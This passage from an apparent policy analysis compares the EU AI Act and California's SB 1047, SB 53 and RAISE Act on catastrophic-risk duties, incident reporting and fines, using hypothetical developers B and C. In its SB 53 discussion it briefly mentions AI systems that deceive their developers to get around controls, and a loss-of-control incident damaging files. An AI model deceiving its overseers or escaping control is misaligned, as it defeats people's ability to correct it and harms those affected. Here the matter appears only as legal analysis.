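| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |
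| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% | Harm or an imminent threat to public safety |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are mainly about openness. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it handles catastrophic risks and to follow that description. C could publish a framework that allowed a 1 in 100 chance of mass deaths, follow it, and break no rule. But SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that told the public the danger was negligible when its internal estimate was 1 in 100 could owe $1 million.

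The outcome also affects what a developer has to report under SB 53. A loss of control that causes death or injury counts as a critical safety incident. If nobody gets hurt, the developer generally has to report it only if the system deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. B might therefore not have to report an incident that damaged only files, although regulators could learn as much from it as from a fatal one.

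SB 1047 would have gone further by forbidding a developer to release a covered system that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties. That nearly describes what C did. But the civil penalty in the table was for violations that had caused harm or posed an imminent threat, and C's lawyers would have argued that a 1 in 100 chance of a disaster at some unknown date was not imminent.

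The EU AI Act comes closer than any other law in force to a rule against taking the risk. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that intentionally or negligently fail to do so. For a company with worldwide sales of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. That is 1,500 times the maximum for a single violation of SB 53 but less than the $5 billion precaution in the earlier example, so a company that cared only about money might prefer to pay the fine. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, which could cost C far more than the fine.
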